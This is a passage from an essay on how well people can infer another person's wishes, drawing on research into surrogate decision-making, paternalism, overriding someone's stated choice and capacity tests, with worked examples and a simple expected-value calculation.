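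Psychologists disagree about how general this exaggeration is. Linda Levine and colleagues argue that much of it arises because researchers ask people to predict how they will feel about an event, but later ask how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes the dispute, in which Wilson and Gilbert have defended the original finding. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls it too simple to conclude that people generally mispredict the strength of their feelings, since some studies find that they underestimate it or get it right. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) note in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* that several of the studies concerned specific and often rare events, such as election results.

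Exaggeration needn't lead to a bad decision either. If the teacher overestimates how much she would enjoy both moving to the coast and staying, she may still rank the two correctly. She is more likely to rank them wrongly if she overestimates only one, perhaps because she pictures the sea every day but never the choir.

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert et al. (2009) tested a way to improve such predictions. They asked undergraduates to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date (25 people) or an evaluation by a peer (88 people). Participants predicted their feelings more accurately when they knew only how another student had reacted than when they had information about the event itself, but they mistakenly believed that information about the event would help more. The National Science Foundation, which funded related research, describes a replication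 in Korea. It adds that people expect a friend's experience to be more useful than a stranger's, although the two were equally useful.

Harvard University's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) summarises the research with the line "Other people know more about our happiness than we do". That overstates the finding, because the other students reported only their own feelings and made no predictions about the participants. It was the participants who predicted better once they had those reports. The daughter's view of how her mother would feel on the coast is just another prediction, so if she wants to use this finding, she could introduce her mother to some widows who have moved there.

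Even a perfect forecast of the mother's feelings would not settle what she values. She may expect to be lonelier by the sea and still want to carry out the plan she made with her husband.

### Traits that friends judge better

Simine Vazire made the kind of comparison the daughter needs, though for personality traits rather than values. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), she collected ratings of 165 people from themselves, four friends each and up to four strangers. She then compared the ratings with how the people did in a series of behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, but their friends were better judges of traits related to intellect. All three groups were about equally good at judging traits such as talkativeness.

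Vazire explains this by how easily others can observe a trait and how much people care about having it. Anxiety is hard to see from outside, so people have an advantage in judging their own. Intelligence is easier for others to see, and most of us want to think we have plenty of it, which makes us poor judges of our own.

In an earlier study with Matthias Mehl, *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire compared people's ratings with recordings of their everyday lives over four days. Close friends and relatives predicted a person's behavior about as accurately as the person did, and each often noticed things that the other missed. Jessie Sun and Vazire later used similar recordings of 248 people in *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (2019). Participants could tell fairly well when they were being outgoing or conscientious, but there was less evidence that they could tell when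 they were being considerate.

It isn't clear where values would fall in Vazire's scheme. They are partly hidden, like anxiety, which suggests that the person herself would judge them better. But people also care what their values imply about them, and someone who likes to think of herself as adventurous may be slower than others to notice that she never goes anywhere. The daughter may be able to see this in her mother. However, the friends who rated people's intelligence in Vazire's study had little to gain from their answers, whereas the daughter would be glad to find that her mother wants to stay.

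Predicting what someone will do is also not the same as knowing what she wants, since the daughter could foresee every missed appointment without knowing the reason for it.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Most research on how well people know each other's wishes comes from medicine, because relatives often have to decide for patients who can't. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies, covering 151 imaginary situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and the surrogates who would decide for them. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would appoint, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand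 did not significantly improve accuracy.

Later studies give similar averages but a wide range. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 papers and found a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. Both extremes come from one trial with 14 pairs. All the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. The trial is too small to show how much a video helps, but it suggests that some surrogates go wrong because they can't picture the illness, even if they know the patient well.

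The evidence on whether conversation helps is mixed. Clayton and colleagues describe a 1998 study of 300 pairs in which surrogates were more accurate if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. In a 2009 study of 2,750 pairs, surrogates who had had such conversations were no more accurate than the others.

Nearly all these studies used questions about treatments. In one exception in the review, 267 pairs were asked how important 24 values were to the person receiving care. Relatives generally knew which values mattered, but they significantly underestimated how important 16 of them were. A relative can evidently know what someone cares about and still misjudge how much, which is a serious problem when trying to work out which of two values that person would put first.

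Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 and over what mattered to them at the end of life, and what they thought mattered to their partners. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% guessed their partner's answer exactly. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The table shows the share of people who got the general direction of a wish wrong. Saying "important" when the partner had said "very important" does not count as an error.

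| Wish | How people answered for themselves | Wrong about their partner |
|---|---|---|
| No life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to regain capacity | 94.6% wanted this | 8.4% |
| Living without pain | 64.5% called it very important | 7.5% |
| Resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped | 63.3% wanted it | 27.3% |
| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | 59.1% would accept it | 30.4% |
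| Choosing where to die | 21.3% called it very important | 41.8% |

People predicted their partners' wishes best on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. A stranger who guessed that every partner would refuse life-prolonging measures would have been right about 95% of the time. People guessing for their own partners were right only 81% of the time, partly because some said they had no idea. They were much less reliable about where their partners wanted to die, which varies more from person to person.

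A study of imaginary strokes, which is also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how misleading a high score can be. In one scenario, surrogates had to say whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and 192 of 200 gave the patient's answer. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so anyone who had said yes every time would have beaten the surrogates without knowing the patients at all. The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect by chance:

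κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the observed agreement was 0.96 and the agreement expected by chance was about 0.951, so kappa was 0.18. Across the four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than 0.18.

When nearly all patients give the same answer, kappa can be low even if relatives predict most answers correctly, because there are few unusual patients for a perceptive relative to identify. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the relatives knew nothing, but a relative who correctly predicts a common wish has given us little evidence of knowing that particular patient.

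Confidence is also a weak guide to accuracy. In the Swiss study, people who thought they knew their partner's general wishes very well averaged 0.66 more correct answers out of 11 than people who admitted they did not know them well. Yet 42% of those who believed they knew were wrong about where their partner wanted to die. True accuracy may be lower, because some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together.

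Despite these poor results, relatives may still be the best outsiders available. Meier and colleagues report that relatives appear to predict patients' wishes more accurately than doctors do. According to *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, one study across several hospitals found that the treatment orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time.

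### What counted as the right answer

All these studies treat the patient's own answer as correct, so whenever a relative disagrees with the patient, the researchers count the relative as wrong. If a wife knows that her husband always sounds braver on a questionnaire than he is in hospital, and answers for him accordingly, they would mark her wrong. The studies therefore can't show whether relatives ever know a patient's values better than the patient does.

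They do count against a relative who claims to know her well enough to overrule her. If he often can't predict what she will say about her own treatment, he has a weak claim to know what she wants beneath what she says. But even if he predicted every answer, that would show only that he knew what she would say.

Another difficulty is that the situations are imaginary. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers would ideally compare a relative's decision with what the patient wants once she is incapacitated, but they can't find that out, so they ask people who can still make decisions what they would want. More than 90% of the situations in the 2006 review involved treatment needed to save or sustain life, which few participants could have experienced themselves.

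People may also have no settled answer about what they would want until they are in the situation. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, discuss this as a problem for AI tools that predict patients' preferences. If people can't reliably forecast what they will want, then testing a prediction against their forecasts is circular. The same objection applies to tests of relatives' predictions.

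According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, an earlier review found that relatives predicted patients' choices more accurately in extreme situations, when they had to choose an answer, and when researchers told them to decide as the patient would. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares this way of testing relatives to *The Newlywed Game*, a television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers. It argues that a preoccupation with scores has distracted researchers from how relatives decide.

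Hypothetical answers are some evidence of what a person values. A woman who has said for twenty years that she would hate to live on a ventilator has told her family something about herself, even though she has never been on one. Such answers are more useful when the person understands the choice and gives the same answer on different occasions than when she has ticked a box once about an illness she can't picture.

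### Seeing one's own values in someone else

Relatives tend to err in the direction of their own values, so general caution is not enough for the daughter. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, ran three studies of how observers decide what someone is "really" like. In the first, people read about characters whose behaviour had changed. They were more likely to say that the new behaviour reflected the character's true self if they thought it was morally better than the old.

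The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently, and participants' own moral views affected what they took to be the true self. The third described a man whose beliefs and feelings conflict. In one version he believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men, and in another he believes it is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the accepting side was his true self, whether it was his belief or his feeling. Since they had all read the same story, the disagreement must have come from the participants rather than the man.

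In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found a similar tendency in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Even Americans with a low opinion of people in general thought the true self was good.

Participants in these experiments were given only a few sentences about an imaginary person, so they had little to go on except their own views. The daughter has known her mother all her life, which may protect her from this bias but also gives her many memories to choose from. If she thinks a good life is one spent among old friends, she may see the choir as showing what her mother really values and the talk of the sea as a phase.

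In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Sandro Ambuehl, B. Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels had some participants decide which payments another participant could choose between. A typical choice was between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The participants who decided often removed the earlier payment because they believed this helped the other person, even though they could have given advice instead.

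The participants removed impatient options even when all the payments were in the future and nobody could be tempted by immediate cash. This suggests they weren't just protecting people from a temptation that they had trouble resisting themselves. Ambuehl and his colleagues found that the participants acted as if they wanted other people to live up to the participants' own ideals. Their decisions in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

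This experiment is about money and waiting, and the participants didn't know the people they were deciding for, so it can't show how often relatives do the same. It does show that sincerely wanting to help doesn't stop people from imposing their own preferences. The daughter may want what is best for her mother and still be describing the retirement she would like for herself.

It is sometimes reasonable to use one's own preferences as evidence of what someone else wants. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that if you know nothing else about a group you belong to, your own preference is a sample of one and worth taking into account. Most people want to avoid pain, so someone who assumes that his wife does too will usually be right. The assumption becomes less useful as people's wishes vary more, and what the other person has said should override it.

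### Choosing differently for other people

Relatives may also predict someone's wishes correctly and then not follow them. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) asked 12 couples aged about 60 to 80 to imagine a life-threatening illness. A burdensome treatment might restore their health, but failure would leave them dead, bedridden or unaware, depending on the scenario. The researchers lowered the chance of success in steps from 90% to 10% and asked each participant at what point they would refuse the treatment for themselves and for their partner.

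On average, people accepted the treatment for their partner at a chance of recovery about nine percentage points lower than for themselves. In interviews, nearly all said they had meant to choose what their partner would want. They also said they had wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. The sample is very small. These figures exclude one couple because one partner had unusual views about health, but including them did not change the direction of the result.

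Batteux and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people predicted that someone else's preferences were much like their own, but were less willing to accept a risk of death for that person. These people had not misread the other person, but they may have feared being responsible for a death or found it hard to let someone go. *Prediction of life-story narrative* mentions another study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly educated white American women, said they gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

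A relative deciding for someone can go wrong in two ways. If he has misjudged what she wants, more information about her may help. If he knows what she wants but can't bring himself to choose it, he needs to admit this, because learning more about her won't change his decision. He should answer "what would she choose?" before he asks himself "what could I live with?"

### Checks a helper can run

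The daughter can test how well she knows her mother by predicting her answers to some questions before asking them. She needs to write the predictions down, because it is easy to believe afterwards that she knew all along. The questions should include some on which people differ, such as whether her mother would rather have a sea view or a spare room for visitors, and whether she would leave the choir if a friend took over as its conductor. For each question, the daughter should also write down what she would guess about any retired teacher. If she gets eight out of ten right and the general guesses would have got seven, most of her success is due to what retired teachers have in common.

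Like the hospital studies, this test measures only how well she can predict what her mother says. If she does badly, she has good reason to doubt her theory, but doing well would not show that her mother is wrong about the sea. The test may also show that, like the relatives who underestimated 16 of 24 values, she knows what her mother cares about but not how much.

Second, the daughter can compare her inference with her own preferences by writing down where she would like her mother to live and where she herself would live in her mother's position. If all three answers are the same, she may still be right, but she should ask whether her evidence would persuade someone who hoped her mother would go. A brother who lives near the coast would be a good person to ask. She can also check whether she has often told her mother what her mother "really" wanted. If she has, and it always matched what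 she wanted herself, she has probably been expressing her own wishes.

The daughter should then look for evidence against her theory. So far she has noticed the choir, the neighbours and the missed appointments, which all fit it. If her mother did want to move, she might be giving away furniture, looking at flats online or asking friends about doctors on the coast. The daughter may have missed these signs because she wasn't looking for them, and her mother may have stopped mentioning them to her because her daughter disapproves.

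The best evidence is something that the daughter's theory and its rivals predict differently. Her mother may have missed the appointments because she is attached to the house, but grief or a dislike of estate agents could also explain them. The daughter could offer to phone the agent and be there for the visit, after writing down what she expects her mother to say. If her mother accepts gratefully and starts clearing out the loft, she was probably avoiding the agent. If her mother finds a new reason to wait, the daughter's theory becomes somewhat more likely, though grief could still explain the delay.

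## Choosing between asking, warning, delaying and overriding

If the daughter runs these checks and still thinks her mother would rather stay, she has to decide what to do. Anyone who acts on an inference about a competent adult can respond in several ways, from asking a question to acting against the person's stated wish. These responses are easier to compare in a smaller decision than selling a house. Suppose a woman asks her brother to cancel her place on a walking holiday he booked for her. He suspects she still wants to go and is only nervous about spending a week with strangers.

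### From asking to overriding

| Response | What the brother does | What might justify going further |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks whether she has gone off walking or is worried about the group | She seems to be missing a fact |
| Inform | Tells her that most of the others are also coming alone | She knows the facts but seems to have lost sight of an aim of her own |
| Remind | Reminds her that in January she said she wanted to meet new people | She is upset or rushed, and waiting would cost her little |
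| Delay | Tells her he will cancel on Friday, the last day for a full refund | She may never get round to deciding, and something has to happen if she doesn't |
| Change the default | Tells her he will keep the place unless she texts him by Friday | Her choice is far from voluntary, the harm is serious and nothing milder would work |
| Override | Keeps the place although she has told him to cancel it | |

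Each response leaves less of the decision to the sister than the one before. The brother needs a particular reason to go further, and disliking her answer isn't one. If he asks and she says she would rather spend the week at home, he should cancel.

When the brother informs his sister, he should include the facts that favour cancelling, such as a forecast of rain. Leaving them out would be what Max Grossmann calls "paternalism by omission" in *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024). Reminders can be abused in the same way. The sister may also have said in March that she wanted a quiet summer, and her brother could easily remember only what she said in January.

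Delay burdens people who have already thought carefully. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, makes this point about the waiting periods that some governments impose on gun purchases, abortions and sterilisations. Laws that let customers cancel a contract after signing are gentler, because customers get what they asked for unless they change their minds. If the holiday company would hold the place until Friday, the brother could similarly cancel at once and tell his sister that she can have it back until then.

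The order in the table is only approximate, because a default that the sister can change with one text may restrict her less than a long delay. Defaults are harder to justify for large groups. *Paternalism and Its Limits*, from the Prague University of Economics and Business, points out that people have different goals and weigh them differently, so a general intervention may help some and harm others.

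How someone intervenes can matter as much as how far they go. Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink. She might keep him from learning about alcohol's appeal, exaggerate its dangers, or, if he has already decided not to drink, hide an invitation from a hard-drinking friend. All three involve deception, but Cholbi thinks hiding the invitation is the least objectionable as paternalism because she shares her son's aim and doubts only that he will stick to it. Exaggerating the dangers interferes with how he weighs his options, and keeping him ignorant removes an option before he can consider it. Cholbi concludes that a paternalist should interfere at the shallowest level that will work, even if her distrust of the other person goes deeper.

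So if the brother invents a cancellation fee, he does something worse than openly waiting until Friday, even though he seems only to be giving information. Even true information can be used to pressure someone. Cholbi cites the philosopher George Tsai's point that someone can overwhelm another person with reasons while hurrying her to decide, leaving her no chance to think about them for herself.

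### How voluntary a choice has to be

For soft paternalists, whether others may interfere with a choice depends on whether it is voluntary enough. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, argues that the riskier a choice is, and the harder its harm would be to reverse, the more voluntary it has to be before others must leave it alone. Someone who cancels a holiday because she is tired and annoyed is choosing voluntarily enough, but if she is about to sign away her house in the same mood, a friend may reasonably ask her to sleep on it.

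Feinberg also allowed the kind of brief check that a rescuer may make at Mill's bridge. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes an earlier statement of this view, under which the state may prevent harmful conduct that affects only the person herself if the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if a temporary intervention is needed to establish whether it is.

Until the rescuer warns the man, ignorance of the danger is by far the most likely explanation for his behaviour. If he understands the warning and keeps walking, the rescuer is no longer entitled to assume ignorance and needs evidence of something else, such as delirium. A warning shouted in a language he doesn't speak doesn't change what the rescuer can assume.

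The sliding standard can be abused, because how serious a harm is depends partly on what one values. A relative who thinks a choice is terrible may keep raising the standard until nobody could meet it. She would then be objecting to the choice while claiming to assess the person making it. Feinberg's view limits this, because once a choice is voluntary enough, the harm is no longer a reason to interfere. The relative can keep to that limit by saying beforehand what would satisfy her, such as the person explaining the risks clearly and giving the same answer a week later.

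The standard may also permit a lot of interference. Begon notes that soft paternalists have used it to defend outright bans on risky activities, arguing that people often don't take part voluntarily. Such a ban also stops people who have thought about the risk and accepted it. A warning or a short delay would affect them much less.

### An illustrative calculation

We can use some made-up numbers to see how the brother's confidence affects what he should do. Let cancelling the holiday, as his sister asked, score 0. If he keeps her place, he gains 10 points for her if she really wants to go and loses 10 if she doesn't. Overriding her costs another 5 points in itself, whether or not he is right. If *p* is the probability that he is right, the expected score for overriding is:

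10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 5 = 20*p* − 15

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. If there were no penalty for overriding, he would only need to be more likely right than wrong.

Now suppose he can ask whether she would like him to keep the place after all. Asking costs 1 point, perhaps because she finds it tiresome, and her answer is correct with probability *q*. He keeps the place only if she says yes. A correct yes has probability *pq* and gains 10, while a mistaken yes has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and loses 10. He doesn't pay the cost of overriding, because she has agreed. The expected score for asking is therefore:

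10*pq* − 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) − 1 = 10(*p* + *q*) − 11

The table compares the three responses when *q* is 0.95.

| Probability that he is right | Cancel as she asked | Override | Ask, and keep the place only on a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −5 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 8.5 |

Asking does best in every row. When *p* is 0.9, it beats overriding until *q* falls to 0.5, when her answer is no more informative than a coin toss. Even if the brother is certain he is right, asking is better as long as *q* is above 0.6, because it gives him a good chance of getting the same result with her agreement.

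The daughter in the previous section's example could use the same calculation. She was right in about 37% of her disagreements with her mother, so overriding would score about −7.6, and she would do much better to follow her mother's wish.

People who want to override someone often say there is no point in asking, since "she would only say no". In these terms, they are claiming that *q* is low, which affects what they would do after a refusal. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.95, a no reduces the probability that the brother is right to 32%, and he should cancel. If *q* is only 0.6, a no leaves it at 86%, and by this calculation he should keep the place even though she has refused twice. He therefore needs evidence, other than her disagreement, that her answers are unreliable.

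### Whether overriding has a price

In this calculation, overriding is a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Suppose the holiday would be so good for the sister that keeping her place gains 40 points if her brother is right, while the other numbers stay the same. Overriding then scores 50*p* − 15, which beats cancelling whenever *p* is above 0.3, so he could have reason to overrule her even if he is more likely to be wrong than right.

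Defenders of sovereignty reject this result because they think the decision belongs to the sister, and her brother may not take it from her however much good he expects to do. Raising the weight against interfering from 5 to 50 would not satisfy them, since a large enough benefit would still outweigh it. Gerald Dworkin found both ways of thinking in Mill and argued that the appeal to good consequences could support only a presumption against interfering.

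A defender of sovereignty can still use the calculation by changing the order of the steps. The brother first asks whether his sister's choice is voluntary enough. If it is, he rules out overriding her and compares only the responses that leave the decision with her. If it isn't, he may consider every response, including overriding. This fits Feinberg's view and prevents a large benefit from making up for a weak inference.

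Philosophers still disagree about whether overriding should ever be ruled out completely. In *Liberalism and Paternalism*, Shafer-Landau (2005) writes that Feinberg's case against legal paternalism had once convinced him, but that he had become less sure, despite strong liberal instincts. Even if extreme cases such as Tom's justify overriding someone's stated wishes, a walking holiday does not.

### Urgency and irreversibility

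Asking has a greater downside when the situation is urgent. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.95, asking is better than overriding as long as its downside is less than 5.5 points. Without an emergency, the downside is much smaller than that, but at the bridge the man may fall while the rescuer is still speaking. Once the rescuer has him by the arm, he can ask with little risk, so he no longer has that excuse for not asking.

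The choice also depends on which mistake would be irreversible. If the brother wrongly keeps a place that his sister can't get a refund for, he might lose her 30 points instead of 10. If the gain stayed at 10, overriding would then beat cancelling only if *p* were above 0.875. But if he cancels the last place and she changes her mind, she can't get it back. He therefore has a reason to wait until Friday, which keeps both options open.

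Delay can also make her answer more reliable. In the calculation, each extra 0.1 on *q* is worth one point. If she answers at the end of a bad day, *q* might be 0.7 and he would score 5 by asking. If waiting loses him one more point but raises *q* to 0.95, he would score 6.5. Waiting would not raise *q* if she has already thought about it for a month. Delay can itself do irreversible harm, as when a patient's condition gets worse while she waits for an operation she has already decided to have.

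Many irreversible decisions, such as having a child or being sterilised, are entirely a person's own to make. On Feinberg's standard, irreversibility is a reason to check more carefully that someone is choosing voluntarily, but it doesn't allow others to choose for her once they have checked.

### What people accept

Experiments suggest that many Americans see a large difference between informing someone and overriding them. In *Free to Fail?* (2023), Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues asked more than 14,000 people whether they would intervene for someone choosing between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The participants knew that this person preferred the gamble only because they were mistaken about the odds. Some participants could give the person the $4 instead of the gamble, while others could correct the mistake and let the person choose.

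In the first study, 86% to 88% of participants were willing to correct the mistake, but only 30% to 34% were willing to impose the $4. It made little difference whether the person had miscalculated the odds or been given false information. Republicans and other participants made very similar decisions.

In a second study the figures were 82.5% and 35.4%. Bartling and colleagues also asked another group to choose for the person, without the option of letting them decide. In this group, 69.8% chose the $4, and the other 30.2% chose the gamble even though they knew the person would prefer the money. This suggests that some of the people who refused to impose the $4 did so because they thought the gamble was better, not because they respected anyone's freedom. Bartling and colleagues estimate that about a third of participants would inform but not restrict because they respected both the person's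 preference and their freedom to choose.

The experiment made informing unusually attractive, because correcting the odds would lead to the same result as imposing the $4. In contrast, smokers who read a health warning often go on smoking. Treger reports in *The public wants the government to protect them from themselves* that people prefer coercive policies to nudges where their own health and safety are concerned. However, Treger asked about government policies, whereas Bartling and colleagues asked participants to decide for one other person. Someone could consistently vote for a seatbelt law and still object to his brother hiding his car keys.

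People who might be helped also seem to prefer being informed to being overridden. *Paternalistic interventions* (Bartling and Srinivasan, 2025) tested this in a large American sample. One participant chose between two bonuses, one of them described so obscurely that it was easy to pick the smaller by mistake. Another participant could either say which bonus was larger and offer a new choice, or override the first choice. Both groups favoured giving information over overriding. People were also more willing to accept help when they had the right to refuse it, so the sister may be more receptive if her brother makes it clear that he will cancel if she still wants him to.

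Other experiments measure how much people value making their own decisions. In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants choose whether their pay would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. On average, participants gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to rely on themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found that most participants valued keeping control of a decision beyond the money it was likely to bring them.

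These results don't show that the brother may take his sister's decision away as long as he makes her better off by 15%. The participants set the price of their own control and could refuse to sell it. The sums were also small, and people may value control over a quiz answer much less than control over where they live.

People offered a milder response do not necessarily give up a harsher one. Grossmann described a risky game to a sample of Americans and let them make rules for someone who would play it. The player could open up to 25 boxes and would win $20 for each, but one box, chosen at random, would wipe out all the winnings. All the rule-makers could limit how many boxes the player opened, and some could also make the player wait a day before deciding.

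Of the rule-makers who could impose a wait, 38.7% did. But 64.5% of this group still set a limit, compared with 67.9% of those who could set only a limit and whose player had to decide at once. Having the extra option made people more likely to interfere in some way. When other rule-makers learned that the player would have a day to think, they expected the player to open about one box fewer, but they didn't relax the limit. Grossmann suggests they may have seen delay as a remedy for moderate mistakes and the limit as protection against extreme ones.

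On average, the rule-makers thought the player should open 9.6 boxes. Someone who cared only about average winnings would open 12 or 13, so their advice was fairly cautious. They left some room for disagreement, since the average limit was 17.5. If the brother makes his sister wait until Friday, he should decide beforehand to accept her answer then, because otherwise the delay will just be another restriction.

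### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off by their own judgement and leave them free to choose otherwise. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein accepts that some bans and mandates are also justified, even to protect people from their own mistakes. People judge the same outcome differently at different times, which complicates using their own judgement as the standard, though it sounds respectful.

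A company might enrol its staff in a savings plan unless they opt out. A new employee of 25 says he would rather spend the money now. On payday he doesn't think about it. At 65 he is pleased to have a pension. The company can say that he is better off by his own judgement at 65, but he could say just as truthfully that he was worse off by his judgement at 25.

If his judgement before the nudge is what counts, the company should nudge him only towards aims he already has. It could then nudge an employee who keeps meaning to save and forgets, but not this one. His judgement when he makes the choice is less useful, because the way the company presents the options may influence it. Sugden makes a similar complaint about preferences that change with the order of the options.

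His judgement afterwards is informed by experience, but the nudge may have affected that too, because people often grow to like what they have. The man with a pension is glad he saved, but if the company had never enrolled him, he might at 65 be glad he had travelled in his thirties. If he would be content either way, the standard permits either default, and the company needs some other reason for preferring one, which it should state.

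A company with many employees can look for evidence that their approval doesn't depend on the nudge. Suppose it automatically enrols half its new staff in a savings plan and leaves the rest to sign up themselves. If those it enrolled are later glad, and those who never joined wish they had, both groups favour saving however the company treated them. This would be much better evidence than the gratitude of the enrolled group alone.

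Bartling and colleagues could avoid most of this difficulty because their experiment concerned a mistake about odds. They recruited recipients who preferred the $4 when the odds were clear, so they knew which option each recipient would choose with the right information. The brother can't check his sister's preference this way. If he keeps her place and she comes home happy, he will know that she enjoyed the holiday, but not how she would have felt after a week at home. Even if she thanks him, that won't show that he was entitled to ignore her.

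The brother could instead ask his sister in advance what to do if she has second thoughts. Cholbi argues that reasonable consent removes the charge of paternalism, because the person's own judgement then supports what is done to them. He mentions psychiatric patients who agree in advance that others may use force to treat them when they are not competent. The sister will be competent throughout, so even if she tells her brother in January to ignore any second thoughts, he should ask her again if she has them in June.

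## Deciding for someone who cannot decide now

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient, S, who, unlike the brother's sister, can no longer be asked what she wants. S is 26 and married. Her heart stopped, and lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but showing no awareness, and she depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive like this.

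It is obvious that S cannot decide. With most patients, somebody has to establish that before anyone else may decide for them.

### How doctors and courts test capacity

Capacity is specific to a particular decision, so a patient may be able to choose between two tablets but not decide about an operation. Clinicians usually look for understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the ability to communicate a choice. In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, Schwan describes appreciation as recognising one's condition and seeing that the decision and its consequences apply to oneself. A man who can list the dangers of untreated diabetes understands them, but he doesn't appreciate them if he is certain, despite his test results, that he doesn't have the disease.

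The statutory test in Northern Ireland is similar, and materially the same as the one in England and Wales. According to the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the person must also be able to retain the information, and she lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain prevents her from deciding. A patient who doesn't understand an operation only because her doctor explained it badly doesn't lack capacity, and the doctor should explain it again.

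A person with a serious mental illness can still be capable of deciding about their own treatment. In *Re C* (1994), a man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. The surgeon gave him at most a 15% chance of surviving without the operation, though he did survive and kept his foot. He had delusions of being a great doctor, but the English High Court found that he understood the information, believed it and had weighed it, so the decision was his.

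The test is easiest to misuse when an assessor judges whether someone is weighing the facts. If he can't imagine a good reason for refusing, he may conclude that the patient hasn't weighed the facts, when in fact she has weighed them differently. Schwan notes that the required level of ability is usually thought to depend on what is at stake. An assessor can therefore abuse it in the same way as Feinberg's sliding standard of voluntariness.

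Schwan cites a 2011 analysis which found that 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of medical inpatients and 68% of patients with learning disabilities lacked capacity. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that, on average, 40% to 45% of psychiatric inpatients lack capacity for treatment decisions. Many of the patients in these groups who lack capacity are awake and have opinions about what should happen to them.

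### Why capacity matters

Schwan compares two cancer patients who both choose chemotherapy over palliative care. Jill understands her choice. Jack is cognitively impaired and does not understand how much longer he might live or how much he would suffer. Most people would say that Jill's choice settles her treatment but that Jack's does not settle his. The usual explanation is that doctors must respect a patient's autonomy only when the patient has the capacity to decide.

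Schwan thinks this explanation conflates two concerns that Enoch separates, non-alienation (which Schwan calls authenticity) and sovereignty. Neither is enough by itself to distinguish Jack's case from Jill's. Jack may have fought for every extra month all his life, in which case chemotherapy fits his commitments as well as it fits Jill's. His body is also his own, just as Jill's is hers, so sovereignty does not obviously distinguish them.

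Schwan answers that when a patient has capacity, letting them decide is likely to satisfy both concerns. If Jill decides, she controls her own treatment and will probably also get the treatment that fits her commitments. Jack may choose treatment he would have hated, so his doctors have to weigh his control over his treatment against his commitments. They can't assume that either has stopped mattering because he failed a capacity test.

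This is a good account of what we owe Jack. Schwan also takes it to show that doctors shouldn't always defer to patients who have capacity, since their choices can also conflict with their commitments. This is harder to accept because it would let Jill's doctor treat her decision as one consideration among several. A capacity threshold is crude, but with one Jill can know in advance that the decision is hers.

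### Three standards for S

When a patient clearly can't decide, whoever decides for her needs a standard. Suppose S once saw a film about a man in a coma and told her husband she would hate to be kept alive like that. Her parents reply that she went to church every week and believed that nobody should end a life.

| Standard | What the decision-maker has to work out | S as she is now | If S became slightly aware and kept pushing the tube away |
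|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgement | What S would choose if she were able to | Depends on whether her remark or her faith is the better guide | At most a clue to what she would have chosen |
| Best interests | What would be best for S, taking her wishes and values into account | Depends also on whether staying alive does her any good | Distress, to weigh against any prospect of recovery |
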